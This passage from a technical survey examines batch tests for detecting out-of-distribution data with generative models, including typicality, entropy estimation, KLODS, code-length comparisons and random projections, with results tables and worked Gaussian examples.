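| | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
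| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

With ten images per batch, the test solves the two best-known cases of the likelihood paradox for Glow, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and FashionMNIST against MNIST. The false-alarm rate for the CIFAR-10 model was 1% at all three batch sizes. Results on NotMNIST varied widely by model. The test needed only two images to detect it with the VAE and between ten and twenty-five with Glow, while with PixelCNN it never flagged NotMNIST more often than FashionMNIST.

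Every batch in these trials came from a single distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues state that they want to detect a change of distribution, not strange individual inputs. Their example is a large batch of only handwritten 1s, which should count as OOD for a model trained on all ten digits, even though each image resembles the training data.

They compared the test with five baselines. Three of these use the same likelihoods or a flow's latent vectors:

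- A t-test checks whether the batch and the training data have the same mean likelihood.
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions of likelihoods.
- The annulus method, covered below, uses the distance of a flow's latent vectors from a sphere.

The other two, maximum mean discrepancy and kernelized Stein discrepancy, compare inputs through the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels.

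The t-test did almost as well as the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, who had expected it to reject too readily because it tolerates no true difference in means. It flagged 44% of SVHN pairs under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, against 42% for the typicality test, both with 1% false alarms. At $M = 10$ and $M = 25$, the two tests never differed by more than two percentage points in power. So at these sizes most of the power comes from averaging the likelihoods in a two-sided test, and little from the bootstrap threshold. The bootstrap should matter more for batches of several hundred, where the overfitting gap becomes visible.

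The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged nothing at $M = 2$, but it did better on the hardest natural-image pair, detecting 89% of CIFAR-10 batches at $M = 25$ under the ImageNet model. The gradient-based tests detected NotMNIST batches that tests using PixelCNN's likelihoods missed. At $M = 10$, maximum mean discrepancy flagged all of these batches and the Stein discrepancy flagged 61%. But they flagged only 27% and 29% of the MNIST batches, all of which the typicality test caught, and both required too much computation to run on the natural images.

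### The annulus method

A flow with a Gaussian latent space seems to allow a more direct test of typicality. If it is well trained, it should map in-distribution images to latent vectors in the thin shell of radius $\sqrt d$ described earlier. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) therefore scored each image by the distance between its latent vector and the sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$.

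With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.075 for the plain likelihood to 0.744. But the AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.229 against CelebA, and from 0.938 to 0.123 against ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. In both cases, the OOD images usually lie closer to the sphere than the CIFAR-10 images do. Choi and colleagues found that Glow maps CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54, so even the training images do not lie at the radius the theory predicts.

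Nalisnick and colleagues adapted the method to batches by averaging the distances and flagging a batch if the average exceeds $d^{1/4}$, which is about 7.4 for these images. This threshold would be very loose for true Gaussian draws, because their distance from the origin has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Under the CIFAR-10 Glow, the method flagged no SVHN batches at any of the three sizes. On FashionMNIST it produced so many false alarms that they left it out of the results.

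In one case, larger batches made the distance test worse. Under the CIFAR-10 Glow, it flagged 39% of ImageNet batches at $M = 2$, 33% at $M = 10$ and 27% at $M = 25$. This happened because its threshold is fixed at 7.4. As the batch grows, the average distance settles near its expected value, and if that value is below the threshold, fewer batches exceed it. The typicality test avoids this because its threshold comes from held-out batches of the same size, so it doesn't need a Gaussian latent space or a flow that fills that space correctly.

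Choi and colleagues' main proposal was a different score, WAIC, which is the mean log-likelihood over an ensemble of models minus the variance. They reported an AUROC of 1.00 against SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this, and *The Signal in the Noise* reported 0.332 in 2026 with a newer kind of flow.

### Recent uses on single inputs

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly test one input at a time ($M = 1$), so the score is the distance between that input's surprisal and the entropy. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) uses this score for diffusion models and calls single-input testing the most difficult setting. *SCOPED* (2025) also applies the definition of the typical set to single inputs, with a threshold calibrated on in-distribution data.

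*The Signal in the Noise* took its single-input version from Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who extended typicality from the likelihood to several statistics of a model at once. It gives AUROCs for continuous flows trained by flow matching, a recent method that does not compute the likelihood during training:

| Trained on | OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality |
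|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |

Typicality greatly improves detection in the two cases where OOD images get the higher likelihood, and slightly worsens it in the other four. Even the gains are modest compared with the batch results. An AUROC of 0.790 on single house numbers would leave an operator with many errors, whereas the 2019 test detected every batch of ten.

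In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the images with the highest typicality scores were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 contains both the most likely and the least likely images in that comparison, so its extremes lie further from the average than any SVHN image. These extremes largely cancel out in a batch, but they cannot when the test uses a single input.

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested the typicality score on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments from a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people, then distorted the test segments in 15 ways that imitate equipment or processing errors. A filter that removed activity above 15 Hz produced the likelihood paradox: the model nearly always gave filtered segments a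 higher likelihood than undistorted ones, so low likelihood detected them with an AUROC of only 0.016. Typicality detected them with an AUROC of 0.975. But its AUROC ranged from 0.504 to 0.975 across the 15 distortions, and it was near chance when the filter removed slow activity.

A batch test can work well even when the results on single inputs are weak. When Bomatter and Gouk removed activity below 8 Hz, the typicality AUROC was 0.546 and the likelihood AUROC was 0.367. If the surprisals are roughly normal with equal spread, a likelihood AUROC of 0.367 means they shifted by about half a standard deviation. A batch test with 1% false alarms would then flag about 99% of batches of 100 independent segments that had all been filtered this way. Segments from one patient are unlikely to be independent, so a real system would need more of them.

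They also estimated the entropy from validation data instead of training data, which removes the overfitting gap. This choice makes a negligible difference on single inputs, as *The Signal in the Noise* had already found for images. That fits the estimate above, in which the gap is small compared with the spread of single surprisals and matters only for large batches.

On tabular data, the two-sided typicality score did worse than the plain likelihood on every aggregate measure, though it did better on some individual datasets. Kim and colleagues found that switching from the likelihood to typicality lowered the flow's average AUROC from 0.8575 to 0.8184. The paradox is rare in these data, so unusually likely inputs are mostly normal, and a two-sided score wrongly penalises them.

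### The blind spot

Leaving the overfitting gap aside, the test statistic for a large batch approaches

$$\Big|\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) + H[Q]\big) - \big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H[P]\big)\Big|.$$

The test therefore compares two cross-entropies, and it cannot detect a source for which they match, however much the source diverges from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues argue in an appendix that the test detects any OOD source, given a large enough batch, unless the source's typical set lies inside the model's, but a great many distributions meet that exception. A source only has to preserve the mean log-likelihood to go undetected, whereas the constructions in the previous section had to preserve the whole distribution of likelihoods.

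In the Gaussian model, for example, let $Q$ have a variance of 1.5 in half of the coordinates and 0.5 in the other half, like a picture with too much contrast at the top and too little at the bottom. The mean of $\|x\|^2$ is still 3,072, so the mean surprisal does not change, but the entropy falls by 221 nats and the KL divergence rises by the same amount. With false alarms at 1%, the test flags about 2% of batches from $Q$, whether they hold ten images or ten thousand. This is above 1% because the surprisals of $Q$ are slightly more spread out. Yet the same test flagged 99% of batches of ten in the earlier example, where the divergence was only 1.2 nats.

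Such a match can easily occur in practice. In the previous section's noise experiments, adding noise to SVHN images lowered their likelihoods from above those of CIFAR-10 to below. At some intermediate noise level, the two datasets' average surprisals must be equal, and the typicality test would then accept batches of any size drawn from the noisy SVHN images. Anyone who can adjust the noise or smoothness of the inputs can search for a setting that produces a match.

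Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow on CelebA and found that, even without any adjustment, its likelihoods for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR likelihoods were even closer to the training average than those of held-out faces, so no threshold could reliably flag CIFAR images without also flagging new faces. PixelCNN fails on NotMNIST for the same reason, as its likelihood histograms for letters and clothing overlap almost perfectly.

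CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with 100 classes, is a less clear case. Under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at $M = 150$. The two datasets take their images from the same larger collection but have different classes, so Nalisnick and colleagues are mistaken when they explain this result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100. Under normal approximations, a detection rate of 20% at this batch size implies that the mean surprisals differ by about 0.14 standard deviations per image. The test would then need batches of roughly 1,200 images to reach 99%, provided that the overfitting gap did not hide the difference altogether. CIFAR-100 may therefore lie just outside the blind spot, detectable in principle but only with a very large pure batch.

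The datasets that a batch test fails to detect can change with the model. For the 2026 flow trained on CelebA, the likelihood AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.728, so the average surprisals probably differ enough for a batch test to work where Glow's failed. But for the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CelebA was 0.496, which suggests that the averages are close. It would be risky to assume that a batch test can separate two datasets because it could with an earlier model.

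*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) uses the typicality test as a baseline for whole batches. According to the paper, the test should be powerful only against changes that move the average likelihood, because it monitors a single number.

Ideally, a test would measure only the divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_\theta)$, but Kim and Yoon point out that computing it is generally infeasible because it requires the density of the unknown source. However, the average surprisal of a batch estimates the sum of the divergence and $H[Q]$, so subtracting an independent estimate of the batch's entropy would give an estimate of the divergence.

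## Estimating the entropy of the incoming batch

Subtracting an estimate of a batch's entropy from its average surprisal closes the typicality test's blind spot. For a batch $x_1,\dots,x_M$ drawn from one source $Q$, let $\hat H$ be an estimate of $H[Q]$ computed from the batch. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) \;-\; \hat H$$

estimates $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$. If $\hat H$ is accurate, the result is near zero only when $Q$ is close to the model. In-distribution batches give $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_\theta)$, which is not exactly zero, so the threshold should again come from held-out batches of the same size. Only large values count as evidence of OOD data.

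The Gaussian source from the previous section, with variance 1.5 in half of the 3,072 coordinates and 0.5 in the other half, shows what the subtraction achieves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the standard closed form for the divergence between two Gaussians. If the second is a standard Gaussian and the first has independent coordinates with means $m_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, it simplifies to

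$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac12\left(\sigma_i^2 + m_i^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_i^2\right).$$

Here the means are zero, so a coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$ contributes $\tfrac12(\sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2)$. That is 0.047 nats for a variance of 1.5 and 0.097 nats for a variance of 0.5. With 1,536 coordinates of each kind, the total is 221 nats.

| | In-distribution | Source $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
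| Mean surprisal | 4,359 | 4,359 |
| Entropy | 4,359 | 4,138 |
| Difference | 0 | 221 |

An operator who knows that the coordinates are independent and Gaussian needs to estimate only their means and variances. With a batch of 25, $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$ then averages about 65 nats for in-distribution data and 286 nats for $Q$, with standard deviations of roughly 2 and 5. These estimates are about 65 nats too high because the logarithm of a noisy variance estimate is too low on average. Held-out batches have the same bias, so calibration removes it. The test then flags practically every batch of 25 from $Q$, whereas the typicality test flagged about 2% of batches even with ten thousand inputs per batch.

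Most of that success comes from knowing that the coordinates are independent, which pixels are not.

### Three estimators

The fitted Gaussian is the simplest estimator that allows for dependence. It computes the batch's covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ and takes the entropy of a Gaussian with that covariance:

$$\hat H = \tfrac12\ln\det(2\pi e\hat\Sigma) = \frac d2\ln(2\pi e) + \tfrac12\ln|\hat\Sigma|.$$

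A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any density with a given covariance. With unlimited data, this estimator would therefore be exact for a Gaussian source and overestimate the entropy of any other, so it would never overestimate the divergence.

A small batch causes the opposite error. The covariance of $M$ points has rank at most $M-1$, so its determinant is zero whenever $M \le d$. The entropy estimate is then minus infinity, which makes the estimated divergence infinite for in-distribution and OOD batches alike. The bias is still large when $M$ is only a few times $d$. For Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions, the estimate is too low by about 471 nats with 6,144 inputs, 80 with 30,720 and 8 with 307,200.

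Calibration helps here too, because the bias does not depend on the true covariance if the data are Gaussian, and the estimate varies by only about 0.6 nats from batch to batch with 6,144 inputs. The main obstacle is that the estimator needs more than 3,072 inputs to work at all.

The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator avoids covariances and uses the distance $\rho_m$ from each input to its nearest neighbour in the batch:

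$$\hat H = \frac dM\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\rho_m + \ln V_d + \ln(M-1) + \gamma,$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a unit ball in $d$ dimensions and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. A ball that reaches from one input to its nearest neighbour holds about $1/M$ of the probability. Dividing that by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density at its centre, and averaging minus the logarithm of the density gives the entropy. The constant $\gamma$ corrects for random variation in how much probability each ball holds.

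The nearest-neighbour estimator works when the density is nearly constant within each ball, a condition that fails badly in 3,072 dimensions. Among 25 draws from the standard Gaussian, a draw's nearest neighbour is about 77 units away, while the shell that holds nearly all the probability has a radius of 55. The entropy estimate is about 1,000 nats too high. Calibration could remove a constant error, but the estimator would still barely separate $P$ from $Q$, because typical distances depend on the total variance, which is the same for both. Under normal approximations, the estimate for $Q$ is only about 8 nats below the estimate for $P$, although the true gap is 221. The estimator therefore has almost as much trouble telling $Q$ from $P$ as the typicality test does.

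The entropy estimate detects repetition very well. If a batch contains copies of one picture, some nearest-neighbour distances are zero and the estimate is minus infinity.

A lossless compressor gives a third estimate, the length of the compressed batch divided by $M$. No decodable code can have an average length below the entropy of its source, so on average this method overestimates the entropy and underestimates the divergence. It has no minimum batch size. A compressor that encodes the whole batch as one file can also exploit similarities between images.

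If the compressor uses 500 nats per image more than necessary, the excess hides a divergence of 221 nats. Over 3,072 pixel values, 221 nats is only about 0.1 bits per value, so the compressor would have to come within that margin of the best possible code for the source. Again, calibration helps only if the excess is similar for familiar and unfamiliar images.

With any estimator, the surprisal and the entropy must be in matching units. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 lowers the entropy of a density over 3,072 values by about 17,000 nats. A compressor measures the entropy of discrete pixel values, so the surprisal must also come from the probabilities of discrete values.

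### What a few samples can certify

Better estimators cannot fully solve these problems. David McAllester and Karl Stratos showed in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the source, one can certify only a very small lower bound on its entropy from a sample.

One form of the theorem is as follows. Let $B$ be any rule that turns a sample $S$ of $N$ independent draws into a lower bound on entropy. Suppose that the bound is valid for every discrete distribution, so that $H[Q] \ge B(S)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever $Q$ is. Then for every $Q$ and every whole number $k \ge 1$,

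$$\Pr\big(B(S) \le \ln(kN^2)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{1}{2k}.$$

The proof compares $Q$ with a second source, which picks at random, with replacement, from a bank of $kN^2$ inputs drawn from $Q$. The second source has an entropy of at most $\ln(kN^2)$, so a valid rule must return a number no higher than that, except with probability $\delta$. But $N$ picks from the bank contain a repeat with probability below $1/(2k)$, and without a repeat they are distributed exactly like $N$ fresh draws from $Q$. The rule must therefore also return a number no higher than $\ln(kN^2)$ on inputs from $Q$, except with a probability not much greater than $\delta$.

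The same limit applies to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For discrete variables, mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either one, so a valid lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy.

With $k = 10$, the cap is 8.7 nats for 25 images and 24 nats for 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Glow's upper bounds on the entropy are about 5,087 nats for SVHN and 7,376 for CIFAR-10. Certifying even 5,000 nats would take roughly $e^{2{,}500}$ images.

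Assumptions about the source can give a lower bound on entropy that samples alone cannot. If a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, and no pixel is close to pure black or white, the images must have at least about 4,360 nats of entropy. This bound fails if later processing smooths the noise away.

Certifying that a batch is in-distribution would require showing that the divergence is small, and hence that the entropy of the source is nearly as high as its average surprisal. The theorem rules this out for image data. Showing that a batch is OOD requires an upper bound on entropy, which any code supplies on average. An entropy estimate can therefore give good evidence that a batch is OOD, but a low estimated divergence never proves that the batch is in-distribution.

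The replaying source also gives a reason to doubt that a detector should estimate the true divergence. A benchmark that draws its images from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set is such a source, with an entropy of at most 9.2 nats. Its true divergence from Glow is more than 7,300 nats, yet nobody would want a detector to flag it. Practical estimators don't flag it because they assume the source is smooth or Gaussian. They therefore measure a coarser quantity than the true divergence, which is an advantage for OOD detection.

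### A Gaussian fit in a flow's latent space

In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020) made the fitted Gaussian practical for small batches. Their method, KLODS, works on a flow's latent vectors instead of pixels. An invertible, smooth map leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the divergence between the source and the model equals that between the source's latent vectors and the Gaussian the flow was trained to match.

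If that Gaussian is standard and the batch's latent vectors have mean $\tilde\mu$ and covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ in $n$ dimensions, the score is

$$\tfrac12\left(-\ln|\tilde\Sigma| + \mathrm{Tr}(\tilde\Sigma) + \tilde\mu^\top\tilde\mu - n\right).$$

The score is the average latent surprisal minus the entropy of the fitted Gaussian. The trace and mean terms come from the surprisal, and the log-determinant comes from the entropy. If OOD latent vectors are more spread out than expected, the trace rises. If they are less spread out, or strongly correlated, the determinant falls, which lowers the entropy and raises the score.

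Zhang and colleagues tested the latent vectors for normality to justify the Gaussian fit. In-distribution data always passed, and nearly all OOD datasets with pixel variance similar to or lower than that of the training data passed too. OOD datasets with higher variance generally failed. Passing only means that the test found no clear evidence against normality. Even when the latent vectors are not Gaussian, the score is still a lower bound on the divergence, as long as the mean and covariance are accurate.

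With a batch of five, nobody can estimate a covariance matrix in 3,072 dimensions. KLODS reduces the problem in two steps:

1. It keeps only the last of Glow's three groups of latent variables, which has 4 × 4 × 48 = 768 values. Earlier work found that the first two groups encode low-level features common to many datasets, while the last encodes features more specific to the training data.
2. It splits those 768 values into 48 channels of 4 × 4 = 16 values, and treats every channel of every image as a draw from a single 16-dimensional distribution.

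Five images then give 240 vectors for estimating a covariance matrix with 136 distinct entries, instead of five vectors for estimating a matrix with 295,296. A single image gives 48 vectors, so the score is also defined for single inputs.

Zhang and colleagues chose the split to suit how OOD latents depend on each other. Neighbouring positions were correlated in a similar way in almost every channel, so pooling the channels preserved the pattern. They found no such shared structure between channels, and splitting the other way, into 16 vectors of 48 values, worked less well.

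KLODS, too, can miss some differences, because pooling hides those that cancel across channels. Suppose the variances of 1.5 and 0.5 in the earlier Gaussian example fall on different positions within each channel. The score is then about 1.15 nats per vector, or 55 nats over the 48 channels, which is the full divergence for these 768 values. But if half of the channels have variance 1.5 throughout and the other half 0.5, the pooled covariance is the identity matrix and the score is zero.

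Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Glow models trained on FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. With batches of five, it had an average AUROC of 98.1%, compared with 64.6% for the typicality test. It also beat GOD2KS, a batch test that compares random projections of the data, by 9.1 percentage points.

The typicality test does worse partly because of the choice of test problems. Many of the OOD datasets had their contrast adjusted so that their likelihoods matched those of in-distribution data. For example, doubling the contrast of SVHN makes its likelihoods match those of CIFAR-10 under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. These cases were designed to defeat likelihood scores, so the average understates how well the typicality test does on unaltered data. However, creating them doesn't require access to the model.

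KLODS also separated two unaltered datasets that the typicality test fails to tell apart. With a Glow trained on CelebA, it distinguished batches of ten CIFAR images from faces with an AUROC of 100%. It had more difficulty separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With batches of 200, its AUROC was around 70%, slightly below the typicality test's 72.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets and to a Glow that had not learned CIFAR-10 well.

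A second manipulation rescales each OOD image's latent vector to the radius where Gaussian draws concentrate, then decodes it. The decoded image still looked much like the original. The annulus method, which measures distance from that radius, fell to an AUROC of exactly 0 because the altered images lay closer to that radius than real in-distribution images did. KLODS performed as before, except that it needed about five more images per batch on problems involving CIFAR-10. However, neither manipulation was designed to evade KLODS, which a source could do by giving its pooled latent vectors zero mean and identity covariance.

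The method depends on the flow mapping in-distribution data to something close to a standard Gaussian. A newer paper, *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing* by Kurscheidt and Vergari, proposes a goodness-of-fit test that can check this. The test computes p-values from latent-space statistics for a held-out dataset and checks whether they are uniform, as they should be if the flow fits.

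KLODS also assumes that the whole batch comes from one distribution, since it fits a single mean and covariance to all the vectors. Zhang and colleagues shuffled each dataset separately and cut it into batches, so each batch came from a single dataset. They also pooled pairs of OOD datasets, such as SVHN and CelebA, and treated each pair as one source. On these pairs, with batches of five, KLODS beat the typicality test by an average of 38.9 points of AUROC. But the pooled batches contained no in-distribution images, so the result does not show how KLODS would perform when most of the batch is in-distribution.

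### Comparing code lengths

The same subtraction also follows from information theory. A model with density $p$ defines an ideal code in which a batch has length $-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_M)$, its total surprisal. If another code, not designed for $P$, gives the batch a much shorter length, the batch has structure that $P$ does not predict.

Kolmogorov and Martin-Löf formalized this idea for random bits. A string of $M$ bits does not look like fair coin flips if a program shorter than $M$ bits can print it. The length of the shortest program that prints the string, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable, so Sabeti and Høst-Madsen replaced it with a universal source coder, a compressor that adapts to its input without knowing the source in advance. They call their approach atypicality.

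*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous data, where no exact counterpart of a universal coder exists. It begins with an extreme example of how likelihood can fail to distinguish between batches. If $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1, every batch in that range has the same likelihood, even one in which all the values are equal. To detect anything, a method must use the batch to construct an alternative distribution.

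They construct it from a statistic $T(x)$, such as a mean or a variance. The method averages $T$ over the batch, then takes the distribution with the highest entropy among those that have this average:

$$P_T(x) = \exp\big(\lambda^\top T(x) - A(\lambda)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is fitted to the batch and $A(\lambda)$ makes the total probability one. Maximum entropy is the cautious choice. The expected code length under $P_T$ is the same for every source with that average, and no other code has a better worst case.

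If $T$ consists of the means and all products of pairs of coordinates, then $P_T$ is the fitted Gaussian, and the saving in code length is exactly $M$ times the KL score from the Gaussian fit. Coding with a general $T$ therefore extends that method to other statistics.

The code must also describe the fitted statistics, or a more elaborate fit would always win. With $|T|$ fitted numbers, the description costs about $\tfrac12|T|\log M$. Abolfazli and colleagues combine many statistics $T_1, T_2, \dots$ and flag the batch if

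$$-\log\Big(\sum_i P'_{T_i}(x^M)\,2^{-L(T_i)-\log^*(i)}\Big) + \tau \;<\; -\log P(x^M).$$

Here $x^M$ is the batch, $P'_{T_i}$ is the distribution that uses the rounded value of the $i$-th statistic, $L(T_i)$ is the number of bits needed to describe that value, $\log^*(i)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which statistic was used, and $\tau$ is a margin. Logarithms are to base 2. Because the sum is at least as large as its largest term, the combined code is never longer than the best single one.

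The longer an alternative code's description, the larger the batch the test needs, because the nats saved on the inputs must exceed the description length. In the Gaussian example, the right alternative saves 221 nats per input. A code that fits two variances, one for each half of the coordinates, reaches that point with the smallest batches. Fitting a separate mean and variance to each of the 3,072 coordinates takes a few dozen inputs, and fitting a full covariance takes more than 100,000. The test therefore works best when the list includes a simple statistic that captures the change, which requires some idea of what changes to expect.

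Abolfazli and colleagues also derive the smallest divergence that a statistic can detect in large batches when the right statistic is known. It shrinks as $1/M$ and grows with the number of fitted values. Their formula gives slower growth than the nearly linear growth they describe. For a 1% false-alarm rate and 99% power, the relevant gap between quantiles of the chi-squared distribution is 9.2 for two fitted values and 93 for 200, so a hundredfold increase in fitted values raises the smallest detectable divergence about tenfold.

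Code lengths also bound the false alarm rate without any held-out data. For any code chosen in advance, the probability that it encodes a batch from $P$ in at least $\tau$ fewer nats than the code based on $P$ is at most $e^{-\tau}$. This is because the chosen code must give each such batch at least $e^\tau$ times its probability under $P$, and the code's probabilities sum to at most one. Flagging a batch only when the code saves at least 4.6 nats over the whole batch therefore limits the false alarm rate to about 1%.

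This guarantee requires $P$ to be the exact distribution of the in-distribution data. A trained model only approximates that distribution, so another code may correct the model's errors and encode every in-distribution image in slightly fewer bits. The total difference grows with $M$ and will eventually exceed any fixed margin, so with a learned model it is safer to set the threshold on held-out batches.

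For real data, Abolfazli and colleagues use a generative network to map the inputs to a standard distribution in a latent space, and compare code lengths there. They report that in most cases this method outperforms other detectors based on generative networks. They assume that the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and test whether that distribution is $P$.

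## Batch tests that use more than the average likelihood

A test based on one average misses every source that leaves that average unchanged. Comparing several averages, or whole distributions, catches more of these sources, but each extra comparison adds noise. Suppose an OOD source shifts one average by four standard errors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test of that average alone detects the shift 92% of the time. If the test instead sums the squared deviations of ten independent averages, and only that one has shifted, the detection rate falls to 58%. With fifty averages it falls to 21%, and getting back to 92% requires a batch about three times as large.

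That drawback is often acceptable when nobody knows in advance which average will shift. But the extra comparisons also pick up errors in the model itself, which cause false alarms on ordinary data.

### Group anomaly detection

Testing a group as a whole is an older idea than the likelihood paradox. Chalapathy, Toth and Chawla (2018), in *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models*, distinguish point-based group anomalies, whose members are individually unusual, from distribution-based ones, whose members each look normal but are unusual as a collection.

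*Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) gives a simple example of the second kind. The in-distribution data come from a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, and in the OOD data the correlation is −0.5. The likelihood of single points has an AUROC of only 0.57. The paper's batch test, described below, reaches 0.67 with 10 points and 0.97 with 100.

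Another example comes from topic models, which describe a document by its mixture of topics. Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, built groups of about 300 points from four Gaussian clusters, or topics. Normal groups mix the topics in one of two ways, and anomalous groups use the same topics in other proportions. The last column below, calculated from their settings, gives the difference in mean surprisal, in nats, between each kind of group and the pooled normal data, all scored under the pooled density.

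| Group | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Shift in mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, type A | 22% | 64% | 3% | 11% | +0.06 |
| Normal, type B | 22% | 3% | 64% | 11% | −0.06 |
| Anomalous | 61% | 10% | 6% | 23% | +0.28 |

The standard error for 300 points is about 0.06 nats, so the average surprisal alone would usually detect the anomalous groups here. This works only because those groups contain more points from the rarer topics. If the four topics were equally common, equally spread out and well separated, every mixture of them would have the same average surprisal.

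A test that is sensitive to proportions has the opposite problem. Topic 2 makes up 32% of the pooled data but either 64% or 3% of each normal group, a difference of more than ten standard errors. A test of whether a group matches the pooled distribution would therefore flag the normal groups too.

Muandet and Schölkopf avoid this by learning from example groups. To measure the similarity of two groups, their one-class support measure machine takes every pair with one point from each group and averages a kernel $k(x, x')$, which measures how similar two points are. It then learns a boundary that encloses most of the training groups. A parameter $\nu$ sets the threshold by capping the share of these groups left outside. With a Gaussian kernel, the method represents two groups identically only if their distributions are identical. The method detected the anomalous groups in the topic example.

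They also tried mixed groups, in a test on 120 groups of simulated particle collisions. Of these, 100 contained only background events and 20 also contained Higgs boson events. Each group had 200 to 500 particles. At each of four assumed Higgs masses, the best method had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.82, with every method's parameters set to give its best result. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because the paper does not give the share of Higgs events in the mixed groups.

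Averaging over all pairs takes time that grows with the square of the group size. *Isolation Distributional Kernel* (Ting, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the Gaussian kernel with one that allows linear time, and reports that the resulting detector runs orders of magnitude faster. These methods also require inputs that are already grouped, which is a more basic limitation for unsorted streams. Chalapathy and colleagues, for example, treat each image as a group of pixels or visual features, so the grouping comes with the data.

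### Random projections of a flow's latent space

The test that Jiang and colleagues propose compares a batch's latent vectors with the distribution they should follow. With only five or ten vectors in thousands of dimensions, a direct comparison is hopeless, so they compare one-dimensional projections:

1. Map each of the $M$ inputs to its latent vector.
2. Draw random directions (50 for most experiments) and project the latent vectors onto each one, which gives $M$ numbers per direction.
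3. For each direction, compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between these numbers and a standard Gaussian. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.
4. Average the distances over all directions.

A theorem they cite shows that if two distributions differ, then under mild conditions a single random direction will almost surely reveal it. The theorem assumes unlimited data. The earlier Gaussian source has variance 1.5 in half of its 3,072 coordinates and 0.5 in the other half. If the flow is the identity map, a random direction gives nearly equal weight to both halves, so the variance along it is typically within about 1.3% of the correct value of 1. Even with 10,000 inputs, an estimate of that variance has a standard error of 1.4%, so a batch of ten is far too small to reveal the difference.

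Random directions have no preferred orientation, so rotating all the latent vectors together doesn't change the score on average. With enough directions, the score therefore depends only on the lengths of the latent vectors and the angles between them. It easily detects a batch of copies of one picture, because those vectors all point the same way. But if the vectors have no strong common direction, the score mostly reflects their lengths, which the annulus method also measures.

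This helps explain why the one-sample version fails with real flows. If a flow maps OOD images closer to the ideal Gaussian than it maps in-distribution images, the test ranks them in the wrong order. The two-sample version fixes this by comparing each projection with the same projection of the training data's latent vectors, so the flow no longer needs to be accurate. The table gives AUROCs for Glow with batches of ten. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

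| Trained on | OOD data | Typicality | One-sample | Two-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
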